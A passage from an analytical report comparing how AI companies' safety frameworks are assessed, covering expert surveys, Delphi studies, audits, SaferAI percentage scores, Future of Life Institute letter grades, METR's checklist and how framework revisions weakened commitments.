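| Audit | Highest, for both the auditor and the company | Internal records, staff and possibly systems | All seven in principle, and the only good basis for compliance and empowerment |

In a survey, experts read the framework and grade each criterion independently. The organiser can recruit specialists in biology, security and corporate governance, which helps because hardly anyone is an expert in all three. But busy respondents may skim, and an average doesn't show whether a C came from agreement or from a mixture of As and Es. The closest example in practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts give letter grades using different criteria.

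In a Delphi study, experts grade anonymously, see a summary of the others' grades and reasons, and then grade again. Anonymity keeps a famous expert's reputation from swaying the group, and the summary lets someone who has spotted an escape clause in a footnote alert the others before the final grades. The method works at scale in this field, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study of 272 experts, though it covered AI risks and not safety frameworks. Experts may still move towards the group's view because they are tired of defending their own. Publishing the first-round grades beside the final ones shows readers how much the grades moved. More rounds also cannot supply information that none of the experts has, such as whether the testing team can delay a release.

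An audit can answer that kind of question. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers, and the differences between them matter a good deal for the rubric. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who is supposed to be responsible. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether the processes exist. To learn how those processes work day to day, the auditor needs operational sources, which include staff interviews and sitting in on meetings. Technical sources are test results, system logs and the auditor's own tests of the models. An auditor who saw only structural sources could confirm that a company has a safety committee but would have little idea whether anyone listens to it, and so could not say much about empowerment.

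Deeper access means higher reviewer fees and more staff time spent answering questions, and every outsider with access is a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Access also does not guarantee candour. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or legal trouble, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

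The choice of auditor also affects how reliable each grade is. Homewood and colleagues judge that the four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little or no background in frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The accountants would be better placed to grade compliance, and the evaluators to grade credibility and robustness, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies could pair the two. Whoever commissions the audit should also check its scope, because a compliance review covers whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate, and so would not grade credibility.

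Parts of an audit can turn back into a checklist. Homewood and colleagues describe how a company might break a broad commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as implemented or not. For example, if the company wants a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) to stay accurate after release, one control could be a quarterly review of the threat model. A reviewer can instead rate each process on a five-level maturity scale, which keeps more detail but takes more work to set up. Homewood and colleagues warn that the review may become box-ticking if the commitments are too vague and nobody makes them more precise. A poor transparency grade therefore suggests that an audit of the same framework may reveal little.

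For now, most assessors cannot choose the third method. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. They propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, but even that would require assessors to use more non-public information and rely less on the company's word than they do now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that no standardised external audits exist.

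That may start to change. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Unless the auditors publish enough detail about staff, resources and internal decisions, outsiders will still have to guess at compliance and empowerment. An assessor can then leave those two grades blank, or grade only the arrangements the company describes and label the grades as based on that description.

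### Six limitations, and no published grades

One of the six limitations that Alaga and colleagues acknowledge is that the grades give companies little guidance. Companies are most likely to complain about this one, because they cannot work out from a D for robustness what to change. Stelling and colleagues similarly object that a criterion such as robustness names an important property but leaves open which practices would satisfy it. Alaga and colleagues say the vagueness is partly deliberate, because nobody yet knows what a good framework contains and a detailed list of required practices could commit the field to the wrong ones.

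That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because assessors now have twelve frameworks to compare and the EU's code of practice is specific about some elements. It still holds for the hardest questions, such as how to show that a very capable model is under control. Either way, assessors can supply much of the missing guidance by explaining each letter grade in a few sentences and naming the change that would have raised it.

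Another limitation is that grading takes expertise in AI safety, which is scarce. Some experts work for the companies or hope to, so a panel should disclose its members' ties. The criteria are also hard to measure objectively. Evidence can narrow the range of reasonable grades for credibility, but careful graders may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

The list of criteria may also be incomplete, and the criteria overlap. For example, resources matter for both feasibility and empowerment, so a company that underfunds its safety team could lose marks twice. An assessor can avoid this by deciding in advance which criterion each piece of evidence counts toward.

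The remaining two limitations concern the letters themselves. Neighbouring tiers are hard to tell apart, and it helps to write down before grading what a B and a C would look like for each criterion. Nor do the seven criteria necessarily deserve equal weight, which matters as soon as someone wants a single overall grade. (Alaga and colleagues mention a formula that multiplies scores together as one option.)

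Nobody seems to have published grades under the rubric. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues described its criteria as proposed but not applied by its authors. GovAI's page for the paper lists no follow-up, and no later use was known by early December 2026, although someone may have tried it in a forum post or a small tracker. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores high on their own 65 criteria to also do well on a rubric like this one. That is plausible but needs testing, because their scores mostly reflect which commitments a company has written down.

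Without any grades, nobody knows how closely two assessors using the rubric would agree. Wang and colleagues' two scorers agreed on about three-quarters of their yes-or-no answers. Six tiers leave more room to differ, since two people picking letters at random would match only one time in six. Anyone who plans to use the rubric should have at least two people grade one framework separately before grading the rest, and report how often they chose the same letter and how often they were within one letter of each other.

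## Graded assessments that have been carried out

Two organisations have graded safety frameworks several times, each using its own method. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores them in percentages. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts for letter grades and gives the panel SaferAI's indicators to work from. Anthropic ranked first in SaferAI's main study, with 34%, and in the institute's Summer 2026 index, with a B-.

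### How SaferAI arrives at a percentage

SaferAI's first ratings graded companies out of 5. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a grade above 4 meant strong risk management, and every company fell far short of that. SaferAI based those ratings on everything a company had published. In the current study, Stelling and colleagues score only the safety framework, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. For instance, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, which means testing a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Its framework does not commit the company to continuing this, so the 2022 work earns no credit. Scoring only the framework also stops large companies from gaining simply because they publish more.

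The study covers the same twelve frameworks as METR's table and scores them on 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from earlier work that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the total score:

- Risk identification (9 criteria): which risks the company considers, how it looks for new ones, and how it models the steps that lead to harm.
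- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria): how much risk the company accepts, what its thresholds are, and when it would halt.
- Risk treatment (21 criteria): security, safeguards, and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
- Risk governance (20 criteria): who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

Each criterion has a short checklist. To score well on the halting criterion, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required standard. It must also describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI scored 50%, with a framework that promises to halt development at its Critical threshold but does not address withdrawing a model.

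The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. A structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and the highest possible standard gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because distinguishing silence from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers. On some criteria, a company can make up for a thin description of its own work by giving outsiders a strong role in checking it.

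OpenAI's result for risk identification shows how the scores combine. The company scored 75% for covering the main known risks and 50% for explaining which risks it leaves out, so its average for known risks is about 63%. It scored 0% for looking for unknown risks and 18% for risk modelling. Known risks and risk modelling each carry 40% of the dimension and unknown risks carry 20%, so the dimension score is 0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18, or about 32%. The overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions, which is 33% for OpenAI.

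One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three dimensions, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. For every score, the researchers published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for raising the score, more than 100,000 words in all. They did not score the frameworks independently of one another, so the study has no agreement rate like the one Wang and colleagues reported for the White House commitments.

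### Low scores and a 54% ceiling

Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored well above the other companies. G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third, ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon got 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
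| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provision any of the twelve companies has written for each criterion. It would include Amazon's account of its security, which fills nearly three pages and names particular encryption standards, G42's risk committee, and Anthropic's schedule for repeating evaluations, the only provision in the study to earn 100%. This framework would score 54%, three times the median, so Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could write much stronger frameworks by copying one another.

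That seems right about what the companies could write, but it is less certain that they could keep all those promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. The ceiling is probably also a little too high, because picking the best of twelve scores on every criterion selects scores on which the researchers happened to be generous, along with the provisions that really are best.

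The combined score reaches 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Governance may score higher because AI companies can adopt practices that banks and nuclear operators have used for decades, such as risk committees and internal audit. The low score for risk analysis is perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to measure some of the risks or show that a safeguard is sufficient.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored 10% or less. All twelve scored below 25% on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues would ideally like companies to express it as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives numbers for deaths and dollars but no probability, and the company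 scored 10% on the criterion that requires one.

Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. No company got more than 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. All twelve companies got 0% for promising that outside evaluators could write up their findings without interference. Many of these findings are that something is missing, which a yes-or-no check of the same items would also have shown. The percentages are more useful where a company has written something and the reader wants to know how much.

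### What the percentages measure

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect whether commitments are present, not how good they are. However, their scale defines 75% as implementation that "appears thorough" and 100% as "exemplary" implementation, which can suggest that the scores measure quality. Because the researchers had only the frameworks to go on, these words can only describe what a company writes about its work. Some readers have taken them to describe actual implementation. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier round of the ratings, explained 100% as exemplary implementation of mitigation measures, and its headline refers to practices rather than frameworks.

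On most criteria, companies score higher by giving more detail and making firmer commitments. Naver scored 90% for how often it evaluates its models because it specifies a three-month interval and a jump in performance that triggers a new test. It scored 0% on whether its tests would reveal everything a model can do. Its tests could miss the same dangerous ability every three months without affecting the 90% score.

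Firmness explains one of the study's odder results. Meta finished a point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers safety practices more widely, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta commits itself more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". (In the previous version of its framework, that sentence had said "will".)

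However, the researchers do not seem to apply the penalty for discretionary language evenly. xAI got the same 50% as OpenAI on halting, although xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which Stelling and colleagues call heavily hedged. They may have given xAI credit because its clause covers systems already in use and OpenAI's does not. But a reader who saw only the two scores would think the commitments were equally strong.

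Four criteria come closer to assessing adequacy, because they require a company to give reasons or evidence that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk low enough. Together they carry about 8% of the total weight, and no company scored above 50% on any of them. Some of the other weights are also surprising, because each dimension counts for a quarter of the total regardless of how many criteria it contains. Explaining why the framework leaves out certain risks is worth 5% of the total, while committing to halt is worth 3.25%. Anthropic scored 50% on halting under the policy that still contained its pause commitment, and a score of zero would have lowered its overall score by less than two points.

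Small differences between scores mean little. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's figures from July 2025, when OpenAI got 10% for explaining which risks it leaves out. The later study gives OpenAI 50%, although the company had not revised its framework in between, and its score for the whole dimension rose from 27% to 32%. Such changes can also cancel out. Compared with a companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic later gained 25 points for naming who is responsible for each risk and lost 25 for its procedures after an incident, while its governance total went from 48% to 49%. The totals are therefore safer to quote than the scores on single criteria, and the one-point overall difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is no reason to prefer either framework.

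Anthropic's score of 34% means roughly that it had written down, firmly and in detail, about a third of what SaferAI would like to see. A company with a higher score has made more commitments that outsiders can hold it to, but its models are not necessarily safer, because safety depends on things the study did not measure.

### Letter grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June and arranged it in grading sheets, with a column for each company and rows based on SaferAI's indicators. The staff drew on SaferAI's evidence, but the institute's own panel did all the scoring. The panel's seven members include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager,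 who directs a research programme on AI governance at Oxford. Not every member grades every domain.

Each reviewer gives a company a single letter for the whole domain. In outline, the institute's scale runs as follows:

- A: a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds and strong accountability.
- B: a robust framework with minor gaps in scope or clarity.
- C: a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance.
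- D: a weak framework with vague risks and safeguards.
- F: no credible framework.

The institute sets no weights, so one reviewer can give the most weight to thresholds and another to who may overrule the safety team. It converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, with steps for plus and minus), averages them and converts the average back to a letter, apparently rounding down. Anthropic averaged 2.66 across all six domains, just below the 2.7 for a B-, so its overall grade is a C+. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers agreed.

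The table gives the safety framework grades for all nine companies, with those from the Future of Life Institute's Summer and Winter 2025 editions for comparison.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D- | D- |
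| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The institute's scale, like SaferAI's, mostly measures coverage, clarity and accountability. No grade on it means that risk would stay acceptable, though the comments show that some reviewers considered whether it would. Reviewers credited Meta with strong threat modelling but marked it down on chemical and biological risks because they thought its framework was inadequate for such a severe threat. They credited Google DeepMind for matching its security to levels defined by the think tank RAND, but criticised it for leaving unclear who decides. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and they considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because the company names nobody with the authority to act on them.

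A reviewer with such knowledge can notice a flaw that no checklist item covers, but readers cannot see how much that flaw affected the grade. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B-. The panel may have decided that Anthropic's new provisions, such as regular risk reports and outside review of some of them, made up for the lost pause commitment. Alternatively, the other reviewers may have outvoted the critic.

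Four of the nine companies have no published framework, and by the institute's own scale all four should get an F. DeepSeek and Mistral did, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. The institute says this is because both had signed a set of Chinese industry commitments on AI safety and because the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. The commitments cannot explain the difference, since DeepSeek had signed the same ones and Mistral had signed the ones from Seoul, so the safety teams are the only stated reason that could. One reviewer also dismissed such commitments as generic. Z.ai had reported in the institute's survey that its Safety Center employs at least ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks and similar product risks. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey, but the institute notes that it has safety staff both in the team that builds its Qwen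 models and in its wider security team.

The institute defines this domain as an evaluation of published frameworks, and a safety team, though good to have, is not part of one. The D- for Z.ai is therefore based on something different from the D for xAI, which has published a framework that the panel considered poor. If assessors want to credit work outside the framework, it would be clearer to grade that work separately. They could then record "no framework" simply as a fact about the company, as METR's index does.

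### How 34% and B- can describe the same company

Anthropic received 34% in one assessment and a B- in another, both using SaferAI's indicators. By American school standards, the first is a clear fail and the second is a respectable pass.

A small part of the gap arises because the two assessments used different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. The institute's panel had version 3.2, from April 2026, and Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which defines catastrophic harm in numbers and covers cyberattacks. But the panel had already given Anthropic a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition, when version 2.2 was still in force. That grade is one step below a B- and sounds far better than 34%.

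Most of the gap probably comes from how each scale defines its top score. SaferAI's criteria are deliberately aspirational, and its 100% is roughly what one might expect of a mature high-risk industry that had solved problems that remain unsolved in AI. A company loses marks for each missing practice even if every competitor lacks it too. The institute also says it grades against absolute standards, but its description of a B allows for minor gaps, and reviewers have to decide which gaps are minor. A reviewer who has just read nine columns of evidence may find it hard to treat an omission common to all of them as major.

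The panel may also accept evidence that SaferAI rejects. SaferAI gave OpenAI 0% for looking for unknown risks, because the criterion requires a dedicated process for finding new dangers in a model before release. On the same indicator, the institute's grading sheet lists OpenAI's red-teaming and its rewards for people who report flaws, which OpenAI's framework describes among its security measures. Each reviewer decides how much credit to give them.

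The two assessments agree much more closely on the companies' ranking than on their scores. Among the five companies that both graded and that have a published framework, the order is the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. An assessor can therefore have some confidence in the ranking but should not convert scores from one scale to the other. A score is also harder to misread when quoted with the median and the policy's date, as in "34%, against a median of 18%, for the policy of May 2025", because readers may take "34%" alone for an exam mark. The 34% figure is out of date for Anthropic's current policy. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone who needs a current percentage should start with those ratings.

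### Grading the Seoul pledges

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has graded companies on their own pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit in its Seoul Commitment Tracker.

Grading lets an assessor consider the word "robust" in the Seoul pledge on model weight security. Amazon describes its security at length, and xAI writes that it has implemented "appropriate information security standards". A lenient presence check might pass both, while SaferAI gave Amazon's security measures 74% and xAI's 0%. Someone grading the Seoul pledge could make a similar distinction.

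These grades cover only what the Seoul commitments require. For example, the commitments do not require a company to let outside evaluators publish freely, so a company could keep all of them and still score 0% on SaferAI's criterion for this. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they cannot be graded on keeping the commitments. A poor grade is harder for the signatories to dismiss, because they agreed to the standards being applied. They can reply to a poor grade from SaferAI that they never agreed to meet standards from nuclear power or aviation.

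## The same frameworks judged both ways

METR's checklist and SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, cover the same twelve companies, so a reader can compare how the two methods judge the same text. As far as anyone can check, both used the same versions. Both used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and OpenAI's text of April 2025. xAI replaced its framework in August 2025, and both appear to quote the new one. Neither gives version numbers for the other eight companies, but Stelling and colleagues recorded revisions only at xAI and Google DeepMind during their study.

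### Element counts beside percentages

METR names companies under each of the nine elements but does not total its ticks by company. The counts below are the number of elements under which it names each company.

| Company | Elements present (of 9) | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
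| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two columns rank the companies in much the same order. Their rank correlation is about 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. (Tied companies share the average of their places, so the six with all nine elements each take rank 3.5.) The element count ranks one company above the other in 50 of the 66 possible pairs. SaferAI's scores give the same order in 46 of those 50, a tie in two and the reverse order in two.

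Someone who only wants to know whether a framework belongs in the upper or lower half of this group could therefore use the checklist alone, which required 108 yes-or-no answers from METR, compared with SaferAI's 780 scores. But the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that either measures safety, because both assess the same documents, and a company that writes a long and careful framework will tend to do well on both.

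Six companies have all nine elements, so the checklist cannot distinguish between them, but their SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%. That 16-point spread is more than half of the 26 points between the best framework and the worst. This is a ceiling effect, in which information is lost because many of those assessed reach the top score. A reader who had only METR's table would have no reason to prefer Anthropic's framework to Microsoft's. The count still distinguishes between the six companies with fewer than nine elements, but the rank correlation among them is 0.75, lower than the overall figure.

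A framework can also contain every element on the checklist and still be very uneven in quality. Microsoft scored 7% for risk identification, tied with Naver and Cohere for the lowest in the group. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, below Naver (18%) and xAI (16%), whose frameworks have five and six elements respectively.

Both reversed pairs involve Magic, which has more elements than xAI and Nvidia but a lower score. SaferAI looks for practices that are not among METR's nine elements, which seems to explain the reversals. For example, xAI describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues call the best published example of its kind. Nvidia has the highest score for risk culture, 75%, because it builds attention to risk into its engineers' daily work.

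So the comparison of totals mixes two differences, because SaferAI uses a graded scale and also has a much longer list. METR could have caught some of what it missed by adding more yes-or-no items. Only the elements that both assessments cover can show what grading itself adds.

### Ticks and grades for single elements

The criteria in this table are the closest matches, though none is identical to METR's element.

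| METR's element | Ticks (of 12) | Closest SaferAI criterion | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weight security | 11 | Security measures | From 0% (xAI, Naver) to 74% (Amazon) |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Safeguards against misuse | From 10% to 40% |
| Halting deployment / development | 9 / 8 | Policy for halting | 50% for four companies, 25% or less for eight |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Testing that matches what attackers could achieve | 0% for five companies, up to 90% (OpenAI) |
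| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Frequency of evaluations | 10% or less for seven companies, up to 100% (Anthropic) |
| Accountability | 12 | Executive risk officer | 0% for eight companies, up to 75% (Anthropic) |
| Accountability | 12 | Internal audit | 0% for seven companies, up to 50% (Microsoft) |

The two methods differ most on accountability. METR requires only that a company state an intention to set up internal and external oversight, and all twelve do. SaferAI grades particular arrangements, such as having a senior executive whose job is to oversee risk, for which the median score is 0%. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for something similar. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit.

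The seven companies with those zeros can still have other forms of oversight. OpenAI scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee above it. G42 scored 90% for both its risk committee and its promise of yearly external audits. Naver, with five elements in all, matched OpenAI's 90% on board oversight. METR's tick is correct for all of these companies, but it could stand for a committee that can overrule the chief executive or for a sentence about seeking outside advice "where relevant". An assessor without time to grade could get much of this detail from a checklist by splitting accountability into separate items for the risk officer, the committees and the audits.

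The two seem to contradict each other on evaluation timing. Nine companies have METR's tick, but only five scored above 10% with SaferAI, so at least four have the tick and a score of 10% or less. The definitions explain most of this. METR accepts stages such as "before deployment" as part of a timeline, while SaferAI wants a company to repeat its tests at fixed intervals and whenever it has used a certain amount of additional computing power. A company that tests each model once before release can therefore satisfy METR and score close to zero with SaferAI.

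The two methods are more consistent with each other on elicitation. METR marks the element absent at five companies, and SaferAI gives five companies 0%. Cohere is in both groups, and the overlap may well be larger. If it is, the checklist shows which companies lack the element, and the grades show how the others differ, with OpenAI at 90% and Anthropic and Microsoft at 75%.

Grades should ideally be a finer version of the checklist's judgement, but those for halting don't follow this pattern. METR finds no commitment to halt development at xAI, but SaferAI gave xAI's halting policy 50%, a score that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta matched. Five companies that METR credits with a commitment to halt development (Google DeepMind, Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia) scored 25% or less. SaferAI combines development and deployment in one criterion, which partly explains xAI's score, because xAI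 writes about shutting down systems already in use.

Grading does not reliably expose weak wording either. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds based on a sentence about thresholds it "may utilize". On risk analysis, the dimension of SaferAI's assessment that covers thresholds, xAI scored 21%, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its score was helped by its halting score and by its statement of what it wants to prevent, which gives figures of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Readers can see the hedging in the quotations that SaferAI publishes with each score, but not in the average.

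### Meta and Google DeepMind under three raters

Graded assessments, like checklists, can produce conflicting verdicts. Three organisations have graded both Meta and Google DeepMind, and they disagree about which is better and by how much.

| Rater | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | C | C- |

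SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree mainly because AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do, such as their safety research and the reports they publish with their models.

Small changes in weights or scores could reverse SaferAI's own ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind. The four dimension scores put Meta ahead by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Meta leads on risk identification, risk analysis and governance, while Google DeepMind leads by seven points on risk treatment, which covers security and safeguards. If risk treatment counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally, Google DeepMind would come first. Stelling and colleagues also lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores after its last revision, and that alone may have put Meta ahead.

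The Future of Life Institute's disagreement with SaferAI is harder to explain, because its panel grades safety frameworks separately from research and used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Differences in evidence therefore explain less, and the reviewers' priorities probably explain more. Like SaferAI, the reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, but they objected that Meta defines the relevant risks narrowly, does not disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over deployment. SaferAI viewed Meta's thresholds more favourably, giving it 50% for describing them in words and Google DeepMind only 25%. Meta's framework may have changed between the two assessments, since the institute says Meta was one of five companies that had published or updated a fuller framework by mid-2026.

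A panel's general outlook can also affect its grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns might lower every grade, but they would not obviously favour Google DeepMind over Meta. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. If so, that bias could affect the ranking.

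SaferAI's one-point difference between these two companies is best read as a tie. AI Lab Watch's 15-point difference is real, but it is mostly in conduct and disclosure, so it is not a reliable way to compare what the companies have promised.

### Revisions that leave the ticks in place

Companies often revise their frameworks, and some revisions weaken a commitment without removing it. The two methods can lead to very different impressions of these revisions.

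xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber abilities. The final framework, in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues report other changes between the two versions. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the new text says only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, which became "may notify".

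Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The company could have had a good reason, since benchmark-specific thresholds go out of date quickly and the first version was only a draft. But it removed the thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded some of them, and without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or wanted to avoid the consequences.

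SaferAI lowered xAI's scores on five criteria. METR's December 2025 count, which came after that change, still includes capability thresholds among xAI's six elements. Including them is generous even by METR's own definition, which refers to levels of specific abilities. xAI's benchmarks for loss of control instead measure how a model behaves, such as how often it lies.

Google DeepMind's framework, which has all nine elements, shows the same pattern between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 defined one threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating" and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also merges two cyber thresholds into one and refers to an "appropriate governance function" where version 2.0 named three internal councils that oversaw decisions. SaferAI lowered the framework's scores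 on four criteria, but a presence check would show no change because the framework still has thresholds and some oversight.

Loosening a requirement doesn't always make a framework worse. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The longer interval may well have led to better tests. METR would have given the same tick before and after the change, and SaferAI gave the six-month version 100%, because its criterion is whether a company specifies an interval, not how short the interval is.

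A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, and in the same month it activated ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards. It says that the main danger from these models is large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that Anthropic could not yet meet the old standard. The change was part of version 2.2, which both METR and SaferAI assessed. That version has the tick for model weight security and a score of 40%, but neither shows that the standard had just become easier to meet.

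### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence. The clause has four conditions, which OpenAI set out when it announced the update:

- It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
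- It would assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

These conditions make the clause narrower than the sentence suggests. If OpenAI applied the third condition strictly, it could rarely use the clause. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and what counts as a meaningful increase is debatable. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition for outsiders, because they would at least know when to look.

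Other companies have similar provisions. Meta stops development only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so the same abilities may no longer trigger a halt once a competitor's model has them. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deployment by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models, which version 2.0 did not. Anthropic reasoned in version 2.2 of its framework that if a competitor already had a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

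This argument has some merit, because a second unsafe model may add little danger to a world that already contains one, and a developer with fixed thresholds could fall behind a less careful rival. But every company can use the same reasoning about every other. Stelling and colleagues note that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline that others measure themselves against. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute made the same complaint about all the developers with frameworks.

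METR's nine elements do not include such clauses, and all four companies have nine ticks. SaferAI considers the clauses when it scores whether a company has shown that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk low enough. OpenAI and Meta each got 25% on this criterion, while Google DeepMind got 50%, the highest score of the twelve, despite its clause. The yes-or-no question "Does the framework let the company weaken its safeguards because of what competitors do?" would catch these clauses more reliably. Answering it requires reading the footnotes but takes no expertise.

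OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained other changes that METR's table could not show. One criticism Fortune reported was that tests of whether a model could spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI's first framework had also described a dedicated process for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found nothing equivalent in the later one and gave it 0% for identifying unknown risks. Someone who saw only that score would probably assume that OpenAI had never considered such a process.

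### The pause commitments

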